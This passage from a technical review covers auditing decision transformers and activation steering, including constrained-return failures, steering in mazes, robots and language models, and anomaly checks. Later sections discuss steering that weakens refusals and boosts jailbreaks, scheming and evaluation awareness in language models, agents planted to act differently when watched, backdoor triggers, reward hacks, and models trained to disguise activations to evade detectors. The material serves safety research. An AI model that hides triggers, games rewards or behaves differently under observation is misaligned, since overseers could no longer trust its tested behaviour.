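Choosing a better request solves the invented example, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a case where it doesn't. In an illustrative version, a good action returns 1 with probability 0.9, a bad action returns 1 with probability 0.1, and both otherwise return 0. The behaviour policy took the good action only 10% of the time, so the two actions are equally common among recordings that returned 1 (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1). When 1 is requested, the model therefore chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, although always taking the good action would average 0.9. The only other return in the data is 0, and requesting it makes the model choose the bad action about 99% of the time.

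Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the obtained return can fall below the request:

$$\text{requested} - \text{obtained} \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest chance that the environment departs from its usual response to an action, $\alpha$ is the share of recordings with the requested return, and $H$ is the number of steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. For the gamble, $\epsilon$ is 0.1, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $H$ is 1, which gives a limit of 2.2. The shortfall over one step can't be more than 1, so this limit rules nothing out. The limit also grows quickly with the length of the episode. With 20 steps and the same $\alpha$, an $\epsilon$ of only 0.001 gives a limit of 8.8 out of a possible 20.

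If the environment is deterministic and the requested return is in the data, the shortfall is 0, but that return may be extremely rare. In another of their examples, with $H$ steps, a request favours the better first action only if it asks for a return whose probability in the recordings is at most $10^{-H/2}$, which is one in ten billion for 20 steps.

A cost limit doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a shortcut returns 10 but half the time causes a collision, which has a cost of 1, while a longer route returns 5 at no cost. A request for a return of 10 and a cost of 0 matches only recordings of the shortcut without a collision, so the model takes the shortcut and collides in half of its episodes. The relabelling used by Liu and colleagues would make this worse, because the "best safe recording" is a lucky shortcut. They warn about lucky recordings and filter out rare outliers, but lucky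 shortcuts would not be rare here, because they make up half of all shortcuts.

Luck may also matter in Dynamic Obstacles, where the agent in some of the fast, successful recordings may have passed close to a ball that happened to move away. An auditor could check how often the agent steps next to a ball when the requested return is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. MemoryDT's task varies only in the room's initial setup, which the theorem allows, so this kind of luck should not affect it.

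### Proposed remedies and their conditions

Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, replaces each return in the training data with an average that luck doesn't affect. It sorts recordings into groups and trains the sorting so that knowing a recording's group doesn't help predict what the environment will do next. It then labels each recording with its group's average return. In the invented example, one group would contain all the risky recordings, labelled −8, and the other all the safe ones, labelled 1. The highest label in the training data would then be 1, and requesting that return would make the model select the safe action.

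ESPER reached the maximum of 1.0 on the gambling task and scored 0.81 on 2048, against 0.57 for the decision transformer. It needs a reasonably good model of how the environment responds, and the way it sorts trajectories can vary between training runs. It also corrects only the average return. An action that returns 2 with probability 0.99 and −98 with probability 0.01 averages 1, so it would get the same label as a safe action that always returns 1. If the rare loss stands for an injury, the auditor still needs a separate limit on it.

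Methods based on a value function also avoid the gamble, because they average over an action's good and bad outcomes before choosing. One of them, conservative Q-learning, also scored 1.0 on the gambling task, and it scored 0.70 on 2048, between the other two. Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain that such methods can combine good parts of different recordings, so they need data on the individual steps but not on whole successful episodes. But the value function must be accurate for the actions it compares.

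Wachi and colleagues leave the trained model as it is and adjust the requests during deployment. For a constrained decision transformer trained on $n$ recordings, they show that the obtained return and cost $J$ are related to the requested pair $z$ by

$$J(z) \approx z + \frac{H^2}{\sqrt{n}}\,F(z)$$

where $F$ is a smooth random function. Because it is smooth, results at one pair of requests give information about nearby pairs. Their method uses this to move cautiously from one pair to the next, and they prove that it stays within the cost budget with high probability while finding nearly the best requests. The proof assumes that the environment is nearly deterministic and that the data cover the requested pair. The first assumption rules out the gamble. The guarantee also concerns average cost, and the procedure requires trials in the real environment.

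### When internal intervention could add something

An auditor can test the model on a grid of requested returns and costs to find out which settings avoid harm in the simulator, where the behaviour changes, and whether requesting a higher return raises the cost. The operator can then restrict users to the settings that passed, and neither step requires access to the model's activations.

An auditor should test a steering vector the same way, by plotting average cost against average return for every request and then adding points for the steered model at several strengths. The vector is useful if it gives a lower cost than any request that achieves the same return. If the steered points fall on the unsteered model's curve, the operator could get the same result by changing the request, without taking the activations off-distribution.

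Steering is most likely to help when one request controls several things at once. For example, lowering MemoryDT's requested return to 0 changes its choice of object but also makes useless actions more likely. Steering along the instruction direction might change only the choice of object, though Bloom and Bailey did not report its effect on the other actions.

Patching can also help explain why a constrained model exceeds its cost limit when the requested return is high. The model may be ignoring the cost-to-go, or the return-to-go may be outweighing it, and a rollout would look the same either way. Patching in cost-to-go activations from a run with a different limit could separate the two explanations, provided that the auditor patches every copy. If the logits do not change at the step where the model exceeds its limit, the model is probably not using the cost-to-go there, and a developer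 would have reason to look at the training data before trying a stronger penalty.

Errors caused by lucky outcomes in the recordings are harder to fix by changing the model's activations. The loss doesn't directly train the model to predict consequences, so its activations may contain no clear signal of how often a gamble fails. In the case where no request reliably selects the good action, an auditor could build a vector that pushes the model towards it, but would first have to know which action is better. The recordings show this, since one action paid off 90% of the time and the other 10%.

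## Activation steering in mazes, gridworlds and robots

Bloom and Bailey tested MemoryDT's instruction direction at a single decision, but a steering vector meant as a safety fix has to work over whole episodes. Other researchers have steered a maze-solving network, a small policy with two routes to one goal, and models that control robot arms, and observed how they then behaved. None of these is a decision transformer, and some of the results depend on how the policy was built. Studies of language models add evidence on how often steering fails and what else it changes.

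### A maze network with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter convolutional network that other researchers had trained with PPO. The network receives an image of a maze and chooses one of four moves or stays put. It earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in a new situation.

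Rollouts alone explained part of this behaviour. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three distances predicted whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to both the corner and the point where the routes split.

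About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that lines up with the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels by eye and found 11 that were active at the location of the cheese. They tested the 11 channels with activation patching. Copying in their activations from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most probable action at the split in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, patching changed the action in 11%, so the channels also carry a little information about something other than the cheese's location.

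A comparison with random channels gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, patching the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese location was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. Patching 11 random channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%. The cheese's location accounts for only about 0.4 percentage points of the effect. Mini and colleagues had expected a larger difference, but an average over all squares can hide a large change at the few squares where the agent has a real choice.

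### Removing the cheese and moving it

To steer the agent, Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, both with the agent at the start. The difference is the cheese vector:

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = h(\text{maze with cheese}) - h(\text{maze without cheese})$$

Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the split, but adding it had no effect. A second vector came from a maze edited to have a path to the extreme top-right corner. Adding it drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

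The evidence suggests that the cheese vector represents cheese at a particular place, not how strongly the agent pursues cheese. Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the image, though not in every maze. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the vector represented how strongly the agent pursues cheese, adding it should have had the opposite effect to subtracting it, but it did not. Adding the vector when the cheese is already visible may give the later layers no new information.

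The most striking intervention changed one activation out of 32,768. Mini and colleagues set a single point in one cheese channel to +5.5, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze. They scored these edits by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to the target:

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 for the edit to one channel and 0.695 for an edit to all 11. These scores are not success rates. An agent that scores 0.65 on a ten-step path has only a 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 1.3% chance of making every move correctly, although it might still arrive after a detour.

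The edits worked less well the further the target was from the path between the start and the top-right corner, which the unedited agent tends to follow. They still raised the score at every distance. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

The single-activation edit is unlikely to work on a decision transformer. A convolutional network's activations are laid out like a map, so an experimenter can choose a square and find the matching activation, but MemoryDT's residual stream has no such layout. The effect of distance is more likely to appear in a decision transformer, because some routes are also more common than others in its training recordings. An auditor should report steering results separately for places the unsteered agent visits often and those it seldom visits. Otherwise, a good average might come mostly from targets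 the agent was likely to reach anyway.

### Two routes from the same square

Mini and colleagues could create a contrasting pair of inputs by deleting the cheese, but an auditor who wants an agent to act differently in the same situation has no such pair. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, studied this problem in a tiny gridworld. The agent starts on the left and can reach the goal on the right by an upper or a lower route, each at least four moves long. Its policy is an MLP that receives only the current observation. Without steering, it takes the upper route 43% of the time and the lower route 57% of the time.

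Poupart and colleagues first tried contrastive activation addition (CAA), the difference between two averages. They put successful trajectories by the upper route in one set and those by the lower route in the other, and gave every timestep the label of its trajectory. With one four-step trajectory per route, the vector is

$$v = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(h_S - h_S) + (h_{U1} - h_{L1}) + (h_{U2} - h_{L2}) + (h_{U3} - h_{L3})\big]$$

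where $S$ is the start and $U$ and $L$ are the later squares on the upper and lower routes. The first term is zero, because the policy receives the same observation at the start whichever way the agent then goes. The rest of the vector describes squares that the agent reaches after choosing. Adding it at the start makes the activation more like those from the upper row. But the usual action there is "right", just as in the lower row, so there is no reason for the agent to become more likely to go up.

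Their own method starts from a temporary objective, here a return of +1 for the upper route and −1 for the lower. Leaving out a correction for data collected by another policy, the vector is

$$v = \mathbb{E}\big[(G_t - b)\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)\big]$$

$G_t$ is the return that followed the action, and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average return. The gradient $\nabla_h \log \pi$ is the direction of change in the activation that raises the action's probability fastest. The method adds up these directions, giving positive weight to actions whose returns were above the baseline and negative weight to those whose returns were below it.

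A simplified calculation shows why this works at the start. Suppose the only actions there are "up", with probability 0.43, and "down", with probability 0.57. Suppose also that the vector acts on the last hidden layer, and let $d$ be the output weights for "up" minus those for "down". The gradient for "up" is $0.57d$ and the gradient for "down" is $-0.43d$. With one trajectory of each kind, the start contributes

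$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(+1)(0.57d) + (-1)(-0.43d)\big] = 0.5d$$

This is exactly the direction that favours "up" over "down". Later on each route, the policy already assigns about 90% probability to its action, so the gradients are much smaller and the choice at the start influences the vector most.

### Results and side effects in the gridworld

The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent took the requested route. K-Steer uses the gradient of a classifier trained to tell the two sets of activations apart. COAST applies a matrix that keeps directions typical of one set and suppresses those typical of the other.

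| Method | Upper route requested | Lower route requested |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| CAA | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning the weights | 0.86 | 0.92 |

CAA, K-Steer and COAST did little better than a random vector, and sometimes worse. The comparison was slightly uneven because Policy Gradient Steering acted on two hidden layers, while these methods acted on one. But the extra layer doesn't explain the difference, since Policy Gradient Steering reached 0.81 in a separate test on the same single layer.

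Policy Gradient Steering scored 0.82 and 0.83 with just one trajectory per route. More data did not reliably improve its score. In another test, its score for the upper route was 0.86 with 16 trajectories, 0.72 with 32 and 0.85 with 64. An auditor should therefore fit the vector several times on different samples before relying on it.

The same vector is applied at every square, so it can push the agent the wrong way. Poupart and colleagues give the action probabilities across the grid, averaged over five fitted vectors. At the start, the probability of "up" rose from 0.42 to 0.73, as intended. On the square above the goal, where the agent needs to go down, the probability of "down" fell from 0.93 to 0.75 and that of "up" rose from 0.05 to 0.19. The average path grew only from about 4.4 to 4.5 steps, but a push in the wrong place could matter in a room with hazards.

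Results were less consistent in a football simulation. Poupart and colleagues steered a team that rarely passed, and its completed passes rose from 6.0 to 29.8 per match. With a random vector that changed the action probabilities by about the same amount, the team completed 5.6. They then tried three objectives on four teams, fitting each vector to the team's own matches. The target behaviour increased in only 5 of the 12 combinations. One team's passes fell from 70.2 to 28.2 per match when it was steered to pass more. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each combination had only five matches and results varied widely between matches.

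A decision transformer could have the same problem with contrastive vectors. Suppose two recordings begin with the same observation and return-to-go but different first actions. The model's activations at the first observation token are identical, so the contrast there is zero. At later tokens, the action is part of the context, and the contrast may only reflect that the agent took it. If the recordings have different returns, the contrast at the start contains only the effect of the return-to-go, which the user can change without steering.

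Policy Gradient Steering needs only an action probability and its gradient, and a decision transformer supplies both, though Poupart and colleagues did not test their method on one. In the two-route task, if the reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly, both routes earn the same return, so the requested return cannot be used to select one of them.

### Finding directions in robot models

Vision-language-action models have more in common with decision transformers. Developers further train a model already trained on images and text to imitate recorded robot demonstrations. The model receives camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. It has no return-to-go, so the instruction is the user's main control.

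Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for steering directions in the model's weights, without using trajectories. They used the fact that an MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

Only the weights $f_i(x)$ depend on the input. Multiplying each vector $w_i$ by the output layer shows which tokens it promotes most. One vector in the robot model π0 promoted "tough", "strength" and related words. Häon and colleagues sampled ten vectors from each layer and found recognisable themes about as often after robot training as before it, even though the trained model produces only action tokens.

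Steering the robot involved choosing a group of vectors whose top tokens matched a concept such as "slow" or "up", then fixing the corresponding $f_i$ at a constant value $\alpha$. Choosing the vectors required no new recordings of slow or upward movement.

In simulation, Häon and colleagues steered OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, on ten tasks in which a robot arm moves several objects or operates an appliance. "Fast" vectors produced movements 27.73% larger on average than "slow" vectors did. The difference was statistically significant in all ten matched comparisons, but its size ranged from less than 0.1 to about 1.4 standard deviations. The comparison is between two interventions, so it does not show whether the "fast" vectors sped the robot up or the "slow" ones held it back. They also do not report how often the steered robot completed its tasks.

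"Up" vectors from the later half of the network displaced the arm about twelve times as far, on average, as those from the earlier half.

### Tests on a physical arm

The hardware experiments ran π0-FAST, a model with 3 billion parameters, on a UR5 robot arm. Häon and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on their own recordings. In 75 of these, the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high level. In another 120, it moved a toy seal to a plate at one of three speeds. The written instructions did not mention height or speed.

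The experiment compared steering with six vectors at a strength of 10 against no intervention, six random vectors, and a prompt with extra words such as "low". Over ten rollouts per condition, the "low" vectors gave the lowest paths, while the "high" vectors gave paths similar to the unsteered robot's. Random vectors also made little difference, and changing the prompt had less effect than steering.

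The speed test has the same pattern, with an effect for "slow" but almost none for "fast". It is weaker evidence because the researchers calculated what every version of the model would do at each step, but the arm carried out only the unsteered action. Steered movements therefore never affected the next camera image. The test shows that the vectors changed the predicted movements, but not that a steered arm would move slowly and still deliver the seal.

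Häon and colleagues suggest that "high" and "fast" had little effect because the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast. They could check this against their recordings, which include three heights and three speeds. If the unsteered arm usually moved at about the middle height, this explanation would be hard to defend.

Miao and colleagues developed COAST in 2026 for this type of model, using activations from successful and failed rollouts. Its weak result in the two-route gridworld may not carry over to robots, because Poupart and colleagues adapted it to a much smaller policy and a different contrast. COAST also labels activations by how a rollout ended, so an auditor should check whether its effect comes from the decisive moments or from what the robot observes after failing.

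Häon and colleagues' method for finding directions depends on the model's vocabulary. A decision transformer for a gridworld has no words, so multiplying its MLP vectors by the output layer would give a list of actions. An auditor could use that list to find a vector for "turn left", but not one for "careful" or "near a hazard". Even when a model has words, the labels can be misleading. Häon and colleagues warn that one group of vectors may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can change between models and tasks.

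The height experiment is still relevant to models trained on mixed recordings, because it suggests that steering can bring out one style of behaviour from the data even when nobody labelled that style. A decision transformer trained on recordings of several drivers might likewise have learned a reckless style that earns the same return as a careful one.

### How often steering fails in language models

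Most steering studies test only a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 language models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. They tested function vectors and task vectors on the full range of models. Both methods condense several worked examples into one vector, which the experimenter puts into a run without examples to check whether the model can still do the task. The study did not test CAA.

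The tests covered 11 word tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating. Da Silva and colleagues compared each model's steered accuracy with its accuracy when given five examples. With the original settings, function vectors recovered at least 90% of the five-example accuracy in only 20% of model-task combinations. Searching over layers, strengths and the number of attention heads raised this to 52%. Task vectors reached the 90% threshold in 35% of combinations.

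Those figures are optimistic, because the researchers kept the best result from all the settings they tried. Even so, function vectors recovered less than half of the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of the combinations. The best layer also varied widely, and Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural difference that explained the failures.

DoLa, a third method tested on ten models, compares the next-word probabilities from different layers to make answers more factual. It clearly helped the original Llama model and helped Pythia somewhat, but most other models gained little or nothing. In a large Qwen model, one truthfulness score fell from 0.44 to 0.39.

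These methods differ enough from contrastive steering that their failure rates do not apply directly to it. The variation between similar models matters more to an auditor, because a layer and strength that worked on one decision transformer may not work on another, or on the same model after retraining.

### When steering weakens a safeguard

A steering vector can work as intended and still make a model less safe. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered language models with CAA, then tried to jailbreak them with prompts designed to get past their refusals. The attacks' success rate rose by up to 57% or fell by up to 50%, depending on the behaviour steered towards.

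Li and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the steering vectors and the activations that control refusal. Suppose one direction $r$, of length 1, represents refusal. Any steering vector can be split into a part along $r$ and a part perpendicular to it:

$$v = (v \cdot r)\,r + v_\perp$$

If $v$ has a length of 10 and a cosine similarity of −0.2 with the refusal direction $r$, adding $v$ moves the activation by −2 along $r$. The developer may have built $v$ to change the model's tone and never tested it on a harmful request.

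Li and colleagues found that subtracting the steering vector's component along $r$ and steering with the remainder, $v_\perp$, restored only some of the lost safety. This may be because later layers turn $v_\perp$ into an effect on refusal, or because the safeguard uses more than one direction. Steering also had larger effects in larger models, and steered models refused more harmless requests.

The equivalent in a decision transformer would be a vector that changes the agent's route but also weakens its response to obstacles. In Bloom's one-layer agent, head 1 suppresses "forward" when a ball is ahead. An auditor could measure whether a proposed vector changes that head's output, but should also count collisions, because removing the known overlap was not enough in language models.

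### Side effects near the repaired behaviour

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured in *PatchBench* how precisely steering repairs a known failure. They call this "activation patching", using "patch" to mean a repair, as in software. All the methods they tested are forms of steering, and none copies an activation from one run into another.

The benchmark contains 400 cases, 50 for each of eight language models, in which the model gave a harmful answer. For each case, Canesse and colleagues generated 19 variants of the harmful request and 10 harmless prompts that resemble it. Five of the harmless prompts keep the request's structure, and five reuse its alarming words in an innocent question. A precise repair makes the model refuse the harmful prompts while still answering the harmless ones.

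They tested four steering methods on four of the models and also measured MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam. AST adds a refusal vector to every prompt. CAST adds it only when the prompt's activations match a chosen pattern, while AdaSteer and AlphaSteer adjust the steering to the prompt. The table gives the change in percentage points after steering in five of the 16 combinations:

| Method and model | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts not refused | MMLU accuracy |
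|---|---|---|---|
| CAST, Llama 8B | +50.3 | −26.3 | −0.07 |
| CAST, Gemma 4B | +40.3 | −22.0 | −0.52 |
| AdaSteer, Mistral 7B | +45.0 | −3.2 | −11.85 |
| AlphaSteer, Mistral 7B | +41.0 | −3.4 | −10.29 |
| AST, Gemma 4B | +68.9 | −70.4 | −17.20 |

The main warning comes from the CAST results, where MMLU accuracy hardly changed but the models refused about a quarter more of the harmless prompts near the repaired failure. Mistral showed the reverse, with few extra refusals but a large fall in exam accuracy. An auditor needs to test both general ability and refusals of harmless prompts, because the harmless-prompt score counts any answer that is not a refusal, even a bad one, and so could miss a general loss of ability.

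The type of damage varied as well. With AlphaSteer, Llama mostly refused harmless prompts that shared the harmful request's structure and seldom refused those that shared its words. A test set containing only harmless prompts with alarming words would have missed most of that damage.

### Controls for steering an agent

Suppose an auditor has built a vector to stop the Dynamic Obstacles agent from hitting balls at a requested return of 0.9. As with MemoryDT's instruction direction, the result needs to be compared with results from random vectors, preferably several. Häon and colleagues used the same random group of six vectors throughout their hardware tests, so they couldn't measure how much random groups differ. If the auditor's vector were no different from 19 random ones, it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of doing best.

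Matching the random vectors by length may not be enough, since the later layers may ignore most random directions. In their football comparison, Poupart and colleagues also matched the change in action probabilities, which they measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For small changes, with the vector scaled by $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^\top F v$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the action probabilities are to each direction. Doubling $\alpha$ should therefore make the KL divergence about four times as large. Matching on KL helps the auditor tell a useful change in behaviour from an equally large but aimless one.

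The auditor should also draw a dose curve by running full episodes at several positive and negative strengths and plotting the number of collisions against $\alpha$. Testing a single strength would have hidden that the cheese vector worked only when subtracted. If the curve levels off or reverses, it also gives the operator an upper limit on strength. The auditor should choose the final strength using different episodes from those used to report the result. Mini and colleagues tuned their single-activation edit on one maze before testing it on others, whereas Da Silva and colleagues reported the best setting for each task, which measures the best effect found rather than the effect of a setting chosen in advance.

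The test episodes should include situations not used to build the vector. For this agent, these could include new starting positions, red balls and requested returns other than 0.9. The auditor should examine the results for each situation separately before pooling them. Mini and colleagues' cheese vector transferred to mazes with cheese in nearly the same place but not to others, and a single average would have obscured this difference.

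Finally, the auditor needs a list of behaviours that should stay the same. Following PatchBench, the list should cover situations similar to the dangerous one, such as a ball beside the agent's path, an empty square ahead and the goal ahead. The goal case is especially important because head 1 counts against entering the goal even more strongly than against hitting a ball. A vector that strengthened this head's output could prevent collisions by keeping the agent away from the goal.

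A chess example shows how a vector can be less specific than its name suggests. Poupart and colleagues built separate vectors for three tactics, each calibrated to a KL divergence of 0.1. By the formula above, the three together should give about 0.3 if their effects on the policy are unrelated and 0.9 if they are identical. The measured value was 0.69, and the improvement on each tactic grew by about half or more when all three vectors were active. The vectors may therefore share a general effect, making the policy more likely to choose the correct puzzle move. Testing each vector on the other two tactics would show how much of its effect is specific to its own tactic.

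The obstacle vector needs the same check for unintended changes to other behaviours, because an agent can also avoid hitting balls by turning on the spot until time runs out.

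## The safety checks in the DT-Circuits toolkit

Most of the researchers in the previous sections wrote separate code for each agent they studied. *DT-Circuits* (Sadhumitha S., 2026) combines activation patching, steering and several safety checks for decision transformers in one open-source Python package. One developer wrote it, and it has had no formal release. Its README describes each check in a sentence or two and reports no measured results, so the best evidence on how well the checks might work comes from published tests of similar methods on other models.

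The package trains a PPO agent in MiniGrid, records its episodes and trains a decision transformer on them. A dashboard lets the user switch off attention heads, MLPs or the connections between them and watch the altered agent play an episode step by step. This can reveal effects that a test at a single decision would miss. The README describes the recordings as expert trajectories, which may be a limitation. If a model is trained only on successes, the low requested return that made Bloom's one-layer agent collide would be outside its training distribution.

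### Features, paths and circuits

A single number in the residual stream often helps to represent several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(h-b)\big), \qquad h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, v_i$$

The matrix $W$ gives each feature a score, and TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The SAE then adds up the features' vectors $v_i$, weighted by their scores, and training makes this sum as close as possible to $h$. For a 128-dimensional stream, an expansion factor of 8 gives 1,024 features, and with $k = 16$ at most 16 are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a ball directly ahead, but the training objective doesn't guarantee this. An SAE may also drop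 information that matters for the action but makes little difference to the sum.

Path patching is a narrower form of activation patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later component, while path patching changes it for only one. To test whether head A affects the action through component B, the experimenter gives B the input

$$h'_B = h_B + \big(z_A^{\text{clean}} - z_A^{\text{corrupt}}\big)$$

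where $h_B$ is B's input in the corrupt run and $z_A$ is the head's output. The other components still receive A's corrupt output. If the action changes, the connection from A to B carries part of the effect.

Automated circuit discovery repeats such tests across the whole model. The version in DT-Circuits, called ACDC, starts with every connection, tries removing them one at a time, and leaves a connection out if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining connections are a candidate circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. If two heads can each compensate for the loss of the other, the search may remove either one and make the other look essential.

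Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, notes that finding a circuit in a language model typically takes a purpose-built analysis for each new task. Yu, Fu and colleagues, in *SafeSeek*, similarly say that methods for locating safety mechanisms generalise poorly because they rely on measures designed for one domain. Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, had more success with a reinforcement learning agent, using a gradient-based search to find subnetworks that kept full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the agent's parameters. Edits based on these circuits succeeded 90% of the time on average. DreamerV3 is not a decision transformer and the search was not ACDC, so these results show only that automated extraction can work on an agent.

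### Looking for a feature that means "watched"

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the agent can tell it is being tested. According to *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by FAR.AI, one training method reduced scheming (the covert pursuit of unintended aims) by a factor of 30 in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini language models. But the models' awareness of their situation also increased during training. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being evaluated in 54% to 80% of cases.

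DT-Circuits has a check for agents that a developer has deliberately trained to behave differently when watched and unwatched. It uses an SAE trained on the agent's residual stream to look for a feature, which Sadhumitha S. calls a "situational awareness switch", that separates watched episodes from unwatched ones. It then traces the attention heads that activate the feature. A positive finding would be a feature that is active in nearly all watched episodes and almost no unwatched ones, or the reverse, and the heads that activate it.

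The check assumes that the agent represents being watched as a single feature and that this feature controls its behaviour. Finding a feature that separates watched from unwatched episodes doesn't establish either assumption. The most likely false alarm is a feature that only detects the cue for being watched. In a gridworld, something in the observation has to provide that cue, such as a red square in the corner. An agent that ignores the square still receives a different observation token when the square is there, so an SAE feature for "red in the corner" would separate the episodes perfectly.

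Differences in behaviour can also cause a false alarm. If the agent takes a shortcut when unwatched, features for the squares along the shortcut will separate watched from unwatched episodes, although those features result from the agent's choice. Comparing only the first timestep of each episode removes this problem, but not the one with the red square.

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) makes a similar comparison between a language model before and after problematic fine-tuning. Its method has two steps, the first of which is to pick the SAE features whose activations differ most. An auditor using DT-Circuits would also need a second step, such as removing the feature's contribution $f_i v_i$ from the residual stream in watched episodes. If the feature is a switch, the agent should then start taking the shortcut.

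The check is most likely to miss a switch that the SAE splits among several features. MemoryDT receives a key in each position as a separate input. Similarly, an SAE could learn a separate "watched" feature for every place from which the agent sees the red square. Each feature would then only weakly separate watched episodes from unwatched ones. The auditor also has to sort the episodes into these two groups before running the check, so the check can't reveal a signal that nobody has thought of.

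A researcher could validate the check by training 20 agents whose behaviour depends on the red square and 20 control agents whose recordings contain the square equally often but whose behaviour doesn't depend on it. Someone who doesn't know which agents are which would then run the check on all 40. The control agents are needed to measure false alarms. Anthropic similarly included two benign models among the five in a blind audit for language models. Even if the check raised no false alarms on the 20 control agents, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

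Success in this experiment would show that the check can find a planted dependence on a visible signal, but not that the agents are deceptive in any richer sense. Each agent has only learned to imitate one set of recordings when the square is present and another when it is absent.

### Flagging unusual routes to the goal

DT-Circuits uses direct logit attribution to measure how much each component contributed to an action, then compares the result with a stored reference profile. Because an agent can make an acceptable move for a bad reason, the toolkit flags cases where the agent achieves its goal but the contributions are atypical. Sadhumitha S. says the check might catch, for example, backdoors (hidden triggers) and reward hacks, in which an agent collects reward by an unintended route.

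In an invented example, two actions have the same logit difference but different contributions:

| | Starting vector | Head | MLP | Forward over right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference profile | +4 | −2 | +1 | +3 |
| Action under test | +1 | +3 | −1 | +3 |

The auditor supplies trusted episodes to build the profile, the episodes to test, and a threshold for how far an action may depart from the profile. A positive finding is a departure above that threshold.

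The contributions depend on what the agent sees as well as the mechanism it is using, but the check assumes that they depend mainly on the mechanism. In Bloom's one-layer agent, a wall ahead and an empty square ahead had opposite effects on the preference for forward over right, through the same weights. The check is therefore most likely to raise a false alarm on a harmless scene that was rare in the trusted episodes. A different requested return could also cause a false alarm. The check is most likely to miss a trigger that acts in an early layer and then uses the usual later components. Direct logit attribution leaves out such indirect effects, so the profile could look normal.

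Sadhumitha S. calls this check "Functional Attribution MAD", where MAD stands for mechanistic anomaly detection. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use almost the same name for a different method. They make many small changes to the model's weights $w$ and record how the loss $\ell$ on each input rises and falls. Inputs that rely on the same mechanism should rise and fall together. The score of a new input $x$ is its average correlation with $n$ trusted inputs $z_i$:

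$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's own output for $x$, and a low score suggests an unusual mechanism.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with planted triggers. They report the AUROC, the ranking score also used in Liu and Chen's tests. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and their method scored between 0.98 and 1.00. One trigger required the model to work out from a short biography that the user was a software engineer. The method scored 0.982 on it, while the Mahalanobis distance between activations scored 0.554. On a model trained to disguise the trigger's activations, the method scored 1.000 and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660.

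These results don't transfer to DT-Circuits, which calculates its attribution profile from activations. A model trained to disguise its activations might therefore evade this check, as such a model evaded the Mahalanobis distance.

Two other findings should concern an auditor of a decision transformer. First, detection was much harder when the trigger was rare in training. Keenan and colleagues rated defences for image classifiers on a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. Their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 when 5% of the training images contained the trigger, but 0.63 when 0.1% did. Second, the trusted data have to be clean. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the averaged score and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a variant that compares classes separately. A reward hack that is common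 in the recordings used to build a reference profile will count as normal.

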